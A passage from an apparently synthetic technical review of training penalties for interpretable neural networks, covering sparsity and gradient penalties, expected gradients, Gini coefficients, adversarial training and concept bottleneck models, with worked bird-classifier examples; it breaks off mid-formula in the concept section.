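# Sparsity, concept supervision and disentanglement as training penalties for interpretable neural networks

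## What it means to train a network to be explainable

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training on examples. Networks classify photographs, grade x-rays and write text, often more accurately than simpler models do, but inspecting a trained network's parameters reveals almost nothing about why it gave a particular answer. Much research tries to explain networks after they have been trained. Explanation regularization instead adds a penalty to the training objective that grows as the network becomes harder to explain. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, described this as optimising a model jointly "to make correct predictions and to explain those predictions well".

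"Hard to explain" has no agreed meaning, and Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first define the term. A penalty implies a definition, whether or not its designer intended one, because it is a formula that measures one particular thing. Under a sparsity penalty, a prediction is hard to explain when it depends on many inputs. Concept penalties apply when units inside the network fail to match properties that people can name, and disentanglement penalties apply when those units carry overlapping information.

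### The parts of a network

Suppose a network has to name the species of a bird in a photograph. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species for this kind of task. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) cropped those photographs to 299 by 299 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the network receives each photograph as a list of 268,203 numbers. It outputs 200 probabilities, one for each species.

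The hidden layers lie between the input and the output. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by parameters, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. Each resulting number is the activation of one hidden unit. In an ordinary network, nobody decides beforehand what a hidden unit should represent. A latent feature is either a single hidden unit or a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of several units.

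The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a network that identifies bird species, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct species. This loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Training lowers the average loss using the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter alone moved slightly. Each step moves every parameter a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this many thousands of times with different photographs.

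The same calculus gives slopes with respect to the inputs. The input gradient for one photograph has 268,203 entries, and a large entry marks a pixel value whose change would alter the output. This gradient is the simplest kind of attribution, a vector that scores each input feature's contribution to one prediction. Researchers therefore use parameter gradients to train networks and input gradients to explain their predictions.

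A regularizer is a term added to the loss to favour some kinds of network over others. A long-established example is the sum of the squared parameters, which discourages extreme values and so makes the network less likely to merely memorise its training examples. An explanation regularizer is also a term in the loss.

### The general objective

For *n* training examples, with photographs *x* and correct species *y*, the developer looks for the parameters θ that minimise

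$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\Omega(f_\theta)$$

where *f* is the network, *L* is the task loss, Ω is the penalty and λ is its strength. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave the same objective with the letter *C* in place of λ, and *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) used the name "interpretability loss" for the added term. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training.

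λ works as an exchange rate. Take two invented bird networks: one has a task loss of 0.30 and a penalty of 5, the other a task loss of 0.34 and a penalty of 2. At λ = 0.01 the totals are 0.35 and 0.36, and the more accurate network wins. At λ = 0.02 they are 0.40 and 0.38, and the more explainable one wins. Nothing in the mathematics picks the right rate. Rudin and colleagues suggested either tuning it on held-out data or asking the user how much accuracy a more interpretable model is worth.

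The second term need not reduce accuracy, because many different networks can fit the same data about equally well. Ross made this point about classifiers on large real data sets, where models with similar accuracy can have quite different boundaries between the classes. If some of those models are also easy to explain, a penalty can steer training towards them with little loss of accuracy. Whether such models exist for a given task has to be tested, and even if they do, a large enough λ will push training past them to less accurate ones.

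The penalty Ω must also have a usable slope with respect to the network's parameters, because training adjusts them by following slopes. A plain count of the pixels that matter stays flat and then jumps, so developers substitute a smoother quantity. The survey also describes a penalty that favours networks which a shallow decision tree can imitate. No convenient formula links the size of the tree to the network's parameters, so the penalty's developers trained a second, small network to estimate it. A human reader's understanding is even harder to express as a quantity with a usable slope.

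### Three faults in a bird classifier

Suppose a network correctly identifies a warbler, but its input gradient has sizeable entries at thousands of pixels, some on the bird and others scattered over leaves and sky. An explanation that lists them all is accurate but of little use. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez started from this problem in *The Neural LASSO*, noting that local explanations become complex when they depend on many features. A sparsity penalty adds up the sizes of the attributions, so training favours a network that bases its prediction for each bird on few inputs.

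Another fault is that a hidden unit may not stand for the concept a developer intends. Wah and colleagues had online workers record 312 yes-or-no attributes for each bird photograph, most of them describing the colour, pattern or shape of a body part. A developer could reserve one hidden unit for one of these attributes, such as "striped chest". Ordinary training doesn't tie that unit to stripes, so its value may be high for plain birds and low for striped ones. For each photograph, a concept penalty measures the gap between each concept unit's value and the human label, then sums the gaps. A concept bottleneck model, the design that Koh and colleagues studied, predicts the species from the concept units alone. A person who sees that the "striped chest" value is wrong can correct it by hand, which is called an intervention, and let the network recompute its answer.

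Two hidden units might both rise when the chest is striped and when the beak is long, in the same proportions. A middling value could then mean a striped bird with a short beak or a plain bird with a long one, and the second unit would not help distinguish them. Rudin and colleagues reproduced a real case from an image network, in which a single unit responded strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. A disentanglement penalty discourages overlap between latent features, measured, for example, by their correlation across photographs. The aim is a disentangled representation. The usual intuition, as described by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, is that a change in one underlying factor of the data should change only one feature of the representation.

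Disentanglement penalties are still useful when a network is trained with concept penalties. Rudin and colleagues pointed out that a network can predict every concept correctly while information about each concept is spread across several units.

### Explaining a finished network instead

The older and more common approach is to explain a trained network without changing it. A researcher might draw the input gradient over the photograph as a heat map, or train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read "striped chest" off the hidden activations. Lipton noted that this approach can be applied to opaque models after the fact without reducing their predictive performance. A training penalty, by contrast, cannot help someone who receives a finished network and cannot retrain it.

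An explanation of a fixed network can't be simpler than the network unless it leaves something out. If the warbler prediction depends on thousands of pixels, a heat map of the top twenty omits most of them. LIME, a popular tool that fits a small linear model around a single prediction, also uses sparsity to keep its explanations short. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) contrasted this with a sparsity penalty in training, which "actually changes the learned model rather than just the explanation". Similarly, Koh and colleagues observed that analyzing a network for a concept after training can fail when the network never formed that concept.

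Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, made the general case against explaining networks after training. They argued that ordinary training optimises only prediction, so nothing in it encourages the structure that explanation methods are meant to find. A probe can show that the activations contain information about stripes without showing that the network uses it to choose a species. The researchers work at Guide Labs, which builds models with interpretability constraints in the training, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their argument shows only that explanations produced after training come without a guarantee, and they accept that each method can succeed in principle.

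*Interpretations are useful (2019)* adds an "explanation error" to the ordinary prediction error, which assumes that the explanation method accurately describes the network. This assumption can fail. Input gradients, for example, describe only the effect of very small changes. A bird network could have gradients close to zero everywhere in a photograph, yet its output could change completely if someone painted over the bird's chest. Penalising the gradients of such a network would make the explanation shorter without removing the network's dependence on the chest.

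Sparse autoencoders are easy to confuse with explanation regularizers because their training objective looks so similar. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, usually trained on the activations of a finished model, that rewrites them as a few active features. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the standard form. The encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer code *z*, the decoder turns *z* back into an approximation ĥ, and training minimises

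$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

that is, the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values in the code. There is a sparsity penalty and there is a λ. But the first term measures how well the autoencoder copies the activations, and has nothing to do with naming birds. The only parameters that move are the autoencoder's own. The bird network gives the same probabilities afterwards as before, for the same internal reasons, and if two of its hidden units carried the same mixture they still do. What the researcher gains is a new description of the activations. *TopK Language Models* (2025) lists two weaknesses of such descriptions: the reconstruction is imperfect, and autoencoders that start from different random values arrive at different features.

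### What each penalty requires in advance

Sparsity penalties are the easiest to set up because they need only the species labels that the task already requires. They rely on the assumption that individual inputs mean something to the reader, which is reasonable for a table with columns such as age or number of past strokes but doubtful for pixels.

Concept penalties require a list of concepts and a label for each concept on the training examples, but no labels for the photographs the network is later used on. In the bird data, non-experts labelled the attributes, and one might call a belly red where another called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave all its photographs the same labels. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112 of the original 312. Someone also has to choose the concepts in advance,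 and the list can omit the property that best separates two species.

Disentanglement penalties can work without concept labels, but only with assumptions about both the model and the data. Locatello and colleagues proved that learning a disentangled representation from unlabelled data is otherwise impossible. One common assumption is that the underlying factors vary independently. This does not hold for birds, because a species with a striped chest also has a characteristic beak, so the two features occur together. Some methods avoid part of the problem by using labelled examples to decide which feature should track which concept.

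### Proxies and readers

Papers on these penalties usually report quantities that a program can compute. For sparsity, this may be the number of features with a non-negligible attribution; for concept supervision, the accuracy of the concept units against their labels; and for disentanglement, one of several scores that compare latent features with the true factors of the data. These are all proxies for readability, which is how well a person can use an explanation for a task such as predicting the network's output, catching an error or changing the result.

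Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by how closely they match an explanation's real use. The most direct kind tests the explanation with its intended users as they do their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. A cheaper kind gives lay people a simplified task. They might use an explanation and an input to predict the model's output, or work out what would have to change to alter it. The cheapest kind involves no people and reports a proxy measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this most appropriate once the proxy has been validated on humans.

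Papers on explainable AI rarely test their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers in the field and could identify only 128, or 0.7%, that did. The search used keywords in titles and abstracts and will have missed some studies, but even if ten times as many papers had tested explanations on people, the share would be only 7%.

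The bird network shows several ways a proxy can improve without readability improving. A prediction that rests on 20 pixels is far sparser than one that rests on 20,000, but a birdwatcher cannot learn much from 20 isolated dots of colour. Rudin and colleagues asked whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. Different measures of sparsity can also conflict, even for simple models. A decision tree with few nodes may still send a typical case down a long path. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) cites a case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones.

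A subtler weakness of concept accuracy is that it does not show what information a unit uses or carries. Because every photograph of a species has the same labels, a network could score perfectly on "striped chest" by recognising the species from its beak, without using the chest. There might also be leakage, where the unit carries extra information that the rest of the network uses, such as whether the background is forest or water. Accuracy remains high, but a reader who thinks the unit represents only stripes will misjudge what happens when its value changes.

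Overlap measures can mislead as well. Suppose stripes and beak length did vary independently and with equal variance. A unit that encoded their sum and a unit that encoded their difference would have zero correlation, but each would still mix the two factors. Scores that compare features with the true factors would detect this, but a developer can compute them only when the factors are already known. Even if a feature tracks one factor perfectly, somebody still has to work out what that factor is, such as the angle of the light.

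Putting readability directly into the training objective is impractical, because each measurement requires a user study and ordinary training updates the parameters thousands of times. Lage and colleagues tried something close to this, scoring a model by how quickly people could predict its output. To limit the number of studies, they first collected a set of accurate models by computer and then chose a few to show to people.

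## Penalties for sparse attributions and what they guarantee

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) wanted to stop networks from making accurate predictions for bad reasons. They cited a model meant to help hospitals prioritise pneumonia patients, which had learned to predict a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma because those in its training data had received better care. A doctor who saw this in an explanation would object, and the researchers looked for a way to turn that objection into a training penalty.

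In their method, an annotator marks the features that should not matter for a training example. The penalty then adds up the squared slopes at the marked places:

$$\Omega=\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

Here A<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if the annotator marked feature *d* of example *n* and 0 otherwise, and ŷ<sub>nk</sub> is the probability the network gives class *k*. The inner sum measures uncertainty. It is highest when all classes are equally probable, and it falls as one class becomes more probable than the others.

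Ross and his co-authors chose not to reward large slopes on the relevant features, because a relevant feature should have a small slope when an example lies far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the slope should be. They also kept the penalty soft, since annotators make mistakes. A network can still use a feature marked as irrelevant if the gain in accuracy is large enough.

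The main drawback is the need for annotation. On an artificial set of tiny images, changing the rule that the network learned required annotating about a thousand examples, or only fifty if every training batch included some of those fifty.

### Dropping the annotator

In *The Neural LASSO*, Ross and colleagues removed the need for marks by penalising the slope of every feature. They also replaced the squares with absolute values, which gives an L1 penalty:

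$$\Omega=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\lVert \nabla_x\, H\big(\tfrac1K,\hat y_i\big)\Big\rVert_1$$

The L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. *H* is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the *K* classes and the network's prediction, which equals the earlier sum of log probabilities divided by −*K*.

Replacing squares with absolute values produces sparsity. A slope of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to a squared penalty, so training gains almost nothing by removing it. Under an L1 penalty, reducing a slope by 0.01 lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the slope was large or small, so small slopes tend to go to zero. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that, under a squared limit, the best gradient at a training point is a multiple of that point for data in which a model can fit each example independently.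 For a photograph, this gradient would look like the photograph, with sizeable entries almost everywhere.

As a side effect, the L1 penalty can make a network less certain. With two classes, the penalised slope equals the slope of the log-odds multiplied by a factor of size |1 − 2*p*|/2, where *p* is the probability of either class. A network can reduce this product by depending on fewer features, but also by keeping *p* close to 0.5. Ross and colleagues noticed in preliminary experiments that their penalised networks were less certain. Lower certainty need not reduce accuracy, but it matters to anyone who reads the probabilities as estimates of risk.

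### Few features per prediction, many in the model

The method is named after the LASSO, a standard technique that puts an L1 penalty on the weights of a linear model. In a linear model the weights are the input gradient, so the LASSO also penalises the gradient. In a network the two penalties differ, because setting all the first-layer weights of a feature to zero removes that feature from every prediction, whereas a gradient penalty acts on each example separately. A feature can have a gradient of zero for one patient and a large gradient for another, because hidden units switch on and off in different parts of the input space.

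Ross and colleagues built an artificial data set to show this. Each example has 49 features and belongs to one of six regions. The label is the sign of the product of two features, and the region determines which two. A correct explanation of any single example includes two features, although a model that covers all six regions needs more.

They defined the effective number of features to measure this kind of sparsity. For each example, they counted the features whose gradient is at least a tenth as large as the largest, then averaged the counts over the examples. If the absolute gradients for one patient are 1.0, 0.5, 0.09 and 0.02, the count is 2. Dividing every gradient by ten leaves the count unchanged, so a network can't improve this measure just by becoming less sensitive overall. The cut-off of one tenth is a convention, and many features just below it could together have a considerable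 effect.

A low effective number means that each explanation is short, but someone may still be unable to learn the whole model from a few explanations, since the next patient's list may contain different features. Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees*, aimed for one short list that holds for every prediction. Their network applies a separate learned function to each input feature and adds up a small selection of the results. They proved a bound on the gap between its error on training data and on new data. The bound grows linearly with the number of selected features and only logarithmically with the number available. Because each function takes only one input, the model can't represent a rule such as the product of two features in the artificial data.

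### When a gradient of zero is wrong

The function *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1) rises with *x* until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the function has saturated and its gradient is 0, so an attribution based on the gradient alone is 0 for the only feature, even though changing *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Common components of neural networks have flat stretches like this one.

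The attribution method integrated gradients avoids the problem by adding up slopes along a straight line from a reference input *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For *x* = 2 and *x*′ = 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. This equals *f*(2) − *f*(0) because integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference, a property called completeness.

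The result depends on the reference. Researchers often use an all-black image, but then *x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub> is zero for every black pixel, and a black pixel gets no credit however much it matters. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, therefore averaged over references drawn from the training data *D*. The integral over α is itself an average over values between 0 and 1, so the two averages combine into one:

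$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

They called the result expected gradients. Suppose half the training data for *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1) lies at 0 and half at 2. For *x* = 2, a reference at 0 gives an attribution of 1 and a reference at 2 gives 0, so the average attribution is 0.5. This equals *f*(2), which is 1, minus the average output over the training data, which is 0.5, so completeness now holds relative to the average output.

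Writing the attribution as one expectation makes it fast enough to compute during training. Integrated gradients normally takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per example. With expected gradients, a developer can draw one reference and one α for each example at each step. With *x* = 2 and a reference of 0, such a draw gives 2 when α is below ½ and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct value of 1. Training consists of many small steps, so the errors largely cancel, as they do when developers estimate the task loss from a small batch. Erion and colleagues reused each batch as its own set of references, pairing every example with another from the same batch. This adds one gradient calculation per step, and every example serves as a reference over a full pass through the data.

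The cancellation is not exact for penalties that use absolute values. If one draw gives +2 and the next −2, the average attribution is 0 but the average absolute value is 2, so training also penalizes attributions that merely vary between draws. The case for using a single reference therefore rests partly on how well it works in practice.

*Shapley Explanation Networks* changes the network instead of the method for estimating Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output as features are switched from reference values to actual ones, taken over every possible order. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so exact calculation is infeasible for a large network. The researchers built networks from small modules, usually with two to four active inputs, that compute Shapley values as part of each prediction, so a penalty can act on these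 values directly. Shallow networks give exact Shapley values. For deep ones, the researchers proved only weaker properties, including completeness.

### L1 or Gini

Once a developer has chosen an attribution, the penalty still has to express what "few features" means. Consider the attribution vectors (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The first concentrates on one feature and the second on none, but both have an L1 norm of 1. The Gini coefficient tells them apart. For non-negative attributions φ over *p* features, it is

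$$G(\varphi)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\varphi_i-\varphi_j|}{2p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\varphi_i}$$

In the first vector, three pairs of features differ by 0.6. Counting each pair in both orders gives 3.6, and dividing by 2 × 4 × 1 gives 0.45. In the second vector, all features are equal, so the coefficient is 0. The maximum with four features is 0.75, and it approaches 1 as the number of features grows. Erion and colleagues used −2*G* as their penalty, so training raises the coefficient.

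Dividing the first vector by ten cuts its L1 norm to 0.1 but leaves its Gini coefficient at 0.45, because the Gini coefficient does not depend on scale. A network can therefore lower an L1 penalty by shrinking all its attributions together, without making any explanation shorter. Erion and colleagues made a related argument about weights: a model with weight 1 on one feature has a larger L1 norm than a model with weight 0.05 on each of ten features, so the penalty favours the less sparse model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second model also responds more weakly to its inputs and might fit the data worse. But it does show that an L1 penalty rewards small values as well as sparse ones, so the task loss has to prevent the model from shrinking them without making them sparser.

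Erion and colleagues also averaged each feature's absolute attribution over the data set and computed the Gini coefficient of these averages. Rewarding a high coefficient encourages sparsity across the whole model. Suppose one patient has attributions (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Each explanation uses only one feature, but the averages are (0.5, 0.5), with a Gini coefficient of 0. The Gini penalty discourages such a model, which the L1 gradient penalty allows. Model-wide sparsity suits their medical application because a model that needs fewer laboratory tests would be cheaper to use for every patient. In that application, the Gini penalty gave sparser models than an L1 penalty on gradients did.

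### Sparsity from adversarial training

Small changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can make a network give a wrong answer. Adversarial training defends against this. For each training example, the developer searches for the change that raises the loss most while moving no feature by more than ε, then trains the network on the changed example. This favours sparse explanations, even though explanations are not part of the procedure.

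Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out why for one-layer models such as logistic regression. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let the score be the weighted sum ⟨*w*, *x*⟩. The loss is *g*(−*y*⟨*w*, *x*⟩), where *g* never decreases, so a higher score for the correct class means a lower loss. The worst possible change moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that hurts the correct answer, and each move costs ε|*w*<sub>i</sub>|. The loss on the changed example is therefore

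$$g\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1-y\langle w,x\rangle\big)$$

This puts ε times the L1 norm of the weights inside the loss. An ordinary L1 penalty is added outside the loss and pushes the weights toward zero with constant strength, whereas here the strength depends on the slope of *g*. For logistic regression, this slope is close to zero when the model is right by a wide margin, so examples it classifies correctly with high confidence contribute little to this push.

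The main theorem describes the average effect of one training step. Chalasani and colleagues first shift each feature so that zero lies midway between its averages for the two classes. They then define the feature's strength *a*<sub>i</sub> as the average of *y* times *x*<sub>i</sub>. For a group *S* of features that is independent of all the others once the label is known, and that does not have all its weights at zero, they proved

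$$\overline{\Delta}_S\le \overline{g'}\,(a_S-\varepsilon)$$

The left side is the average movement of the group's weights away from zero. On the right side, *a*<sub>S</sub> is the group's average strength, which is positive when the weights point the right way, and the factor in front is the average slope of *g*. With ε = 0.1, the right side is negative for a feature of strength 0.03 (unless the slope is zero), so the feature's weight shrinks on average. For a feature of strength 0.5 the right side is positive, so the weight can grow but won't necessarily do so. Adversarial training thus removes features whose link to the label is weaker than the changes the model has to withstand.

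The proof covers only one-layer networks and describes a single training step, not the end of training. In these networks, a feature's integrated gradient is proportional to its weight times its distance from the reference, so sparse weights give sparse attributions. When *g* is convex, adversarial training of these networks is exactly equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty on how much the integrated gradients of the loss can change under the allowed input perturbations.

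Chalasani and colleagues then tested whether the effect extends to deep networks. They measured how much adversarial training and an L1 penalty on the weights each raised the Gini coefficient of integrated gradients compared with normal training.

| Data set | Network | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost (points) | Gini gain, L1 on weights | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | deep | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
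| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | deep | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | deep | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom (table) | one layer | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase (table) | one layer | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

In the one-layer models, the two methods do about equally well, as expected from the mathematics. In the deep networks, adversarial training gains roughly four to fifteen times as much as the other method, a difference the theorem does not explain. The gains on images are still modest on a scale from 0 to 1.

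### Other norms and deeper networks

*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) argues that, for networks of any depth, adversarial training is approximately the same as ordinary training with an L1 penalty on the input gradient of the loss. If a change δ is small, the loss at *x* + δ is close to the loss at *x* plus the dot product of δ and the gradient. When each entry of δ is at most ε in absolute value, the largest possible value of this product is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. The error of the approximation grows with the square of the size of δ, so the argument is weakest for large changes.

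A different limit on the change gives a different penalty, known as the dual norm. If the developer divides the image into patches and limits the total change within each one, the penalty applies to the gradient patch by patch and can reduce it to zero across whole patches. Gong and colleagues also derived an "elastic net", which combines an L1 penalty with a squared one. They expected the squared part to make explanations more stable, and the elastic net did give the most similar maps when they retrained networks from different random starting values with a tenth of the training data exchanged.

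On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, their mildest L1 version raised the Gini coefficient of the gradients from 0.47 to 0.57 and accuracy from 89.0% to 90.5%. The strongest raised the Gini coefficient to 0.66 but lowered accuracy to 78.9%. They also removed the most or least highlighted pixels and measured how much predictive power remained in the data, to check whether the highlighted pixels carried the information needed for the task. The score rose from 1.81 for ordinary training to 2.95 for the mildest L1 version, but was only 1.97 for the strongest, so past a certain point sparser maps were less informative about the task.

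Penalising the gradient directly, as *The Neural LASSO* does, did not produce structured maps in the same study, which Gong and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of optimising such a penalty. The earlier results are consistent with this, since the direct penalty hardly changed the effective number of features on CIFAR-10. Training with two mathematically similar objectives can evidently produce different networks.

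The theory has since moved beyond a single layer. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and a variant of adversarial training. They let the amount of data and the number of hidden units grow without limit while ε and the penalty on the weights shrink at matching rates. In this limit, they proved, training selects from the classifiers with the lowest possible loss one that minimises

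$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

The first term is the L1 norm of the gradient averaged over the data distribution μ. The second measures the function's complexity, with a weight α that depends on the two rates. The variant matches the usual form of adversarial training only for special loss functions, and the theorem does not cover deeper networks, which Lunk and colleagues tested experimentally. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training with a small ε made the gradients sparser and markedly reduced their L1 norm, while accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. Neither limiting the Euclidean length of the change nor penalizing the weights made the gradients sparser by their measure, which supports the idea that the sparsity comes from the per-feature limit.

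The accuracy lost in making gradients sparser depends heavily on the setting. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) allowed changes of up to a tenth of the pixel range on CIFAR-10. The Gini coefficient of the gradients rose from 0.49 to 0.68, and accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. On ImageNette, the coefficient rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%.

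The researchers also found that adding noise to an image changed the explanations of adversarially trained networks less, consistent with the stability result for one-layer models. But the explanations changed more relative to the change in the network's output, so two images with almost identical outputs could have noticeably different explanations. Blurring the activations of an early layer during training reduced this problem and preserved most of the sparsity.

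### Slopes at the training points

A gradient penalty checks the network only at the training examples. Suppose a model scores a patient's risk from the number of past strokes, *x*, with the function

$$f(x)=x-\frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{2\pi}$$

Suppose a model's score is *x* − sin(2π*x*)/(2π), where *x* is the patient's number of strokes. Its slope is 1 − cos(2π*x*), which is zero at every whole number. Since the number of strokes is always a whole number, a penalty on this slope is zero for every patient, even though the score equals the number of strokes and depends on nothing else.

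Heo, Piratla and colleagues (*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, 2023) produced the same failure in a trained network. They used artificial data with two features and penalised the slope of the network's output with respect to the second, so that the network would ignore it. The boundary between the classes ran parallel to the second axis at every training point, as the penalty required, but curved between the points, so the prediction still depended on the second feature. Adding a strong penalty on the weights straightened the boundary. They also proved, for a simpler class of models, that zero slopes at the training points make a function ignore a feature elsewhere only if the function is very smooth. Forcing a network to be that smooth can reduce its accuracy.

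Heo and colleagues instead changed the irrelevant features during training and required the prediction to stay correct. This tests the network away from the training points, but it becomes less effective as the number of irrelevant features grows. In one linear example, *D* irrelevant features copy the answer exactly and one relevant feature contains a noisy version of it. Adding random noise to the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of *K*/(*K* + *D*), where *K* is larger when the relevant feature is less noisy. With *K* = 10, the weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature and 0.1 for ninety. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining the method with a gradient penalty.

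Expected gradients would reveal that the stroke model depends on the number of strokes, because the line from 0 strokes to 3 crosses the stretches between whole numbers where the model's output changes steeply. Erion and colleagues argued for expected gradients, their method, on these grounds, saying that penalties on gradients often leave a model's underlying decision-making unchanged.

A gradient penalty can also fail because it acts on the wrong output. Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and convert the logits to probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding the same function to every logit therefore changes the logits' gradients without changing any prediction. Take two classes with logits 3*x*₁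 + 2*x*₂ and 0. Subtracting 2*x*₂ from both gives 3*x*₁ and −2*x*₂. The first logit now depends only on *x*₁, but the probabilities still depend on both features. The two penalties by Ross and his co-authors avoid this problem because they use log probabilities.

### Correlated features

Suppose that two blood measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are equal for every patient. The models *x*₁, *x*₂ and ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ then make identical predictions. Their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), all with an L1 norm of 1, so an L1 penalty is the same for all three. The Gini coefficients of these gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A Gini penalty therefore favours the first two models equally, and chance details of training determine which one results. A squared penalty favours the even split.

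If the model uses only *x*₁, an explanation that lists only *x*₁ is correct about the model, but a doctor may wrongly conclude from it that *x*₂ has no connection with the disease. The theorem of Chalasani and colleagues does not determine which of the two features the model will use, because two copies of a measurement must belong to the same group *S* and the theorem limits only the group's average.

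A single sparse explanation of a trained network can hide other rules that would work equally well, as the tiny images in *Right for the Right Reasons* show. Images in one class had four corner pixels of the same colour and three top-middle pixels of different colours, while images in the other class had neither property. Either rule was enough for perfect accuracy. The network learned the corner rule every time, and its explanations did not reveal the other rule. Ross and colleagues then trained a second network with a penalty for using the first network's features, and it learned the top-middle rule. A third network, penalised for using both sets of features, did no better than guessing. Repeated training can reveal alternative rules, but it requires training several networks.

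Attributions spread across related features are sometimes more informative than sparse ones. Erion and colleagues predicted how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs from the activity of their genes, many of which rise and fall together. They noted that an ordinary network may rely on a single gene from each related group, so their penalty encouraged similar attributions for genes that are known to interact. The resulting network predicted drug response more accurately, and its most important genes matched more of the known biological pathways.

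### Pixels without names

Correlation is strongest in photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours and a sparse map may keep a few of them and drop the rest. Bhusal and colleagues showed maps from adversarially trained networks to graduate students with experience in computer vision. Some described the maps as "sharper but incomplete" and said the maps missed structure around the object.

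Penalties on patches can produce more connected regions, but the resulting maps still only show where the network is sensitive. A map that highlights a warbler's whole chest does not show whether the stripes, the colour or the outline affected the prediction.

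## Penalties for departing from human concepts and what they guarantee

A concept bottleneck model has a unit for each of several properties, such as stripes, and predicts the species from those units alone. Koh and colleagues took an ordinary network and resized one layer to *k* units, one for each labelled concept. The layers up to and including this one form a concept encoder *g*, which turns a photograph *x* into *k* concept values. The later layers form a label predictor *f*, which predicts the species from those values, so the network computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). They built a similar model that predicts the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

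Resizing a layer limits how many numbers pass through it but doesn't give them a meaning. That is the job of the penalty. In joint training, the developer minimises

$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

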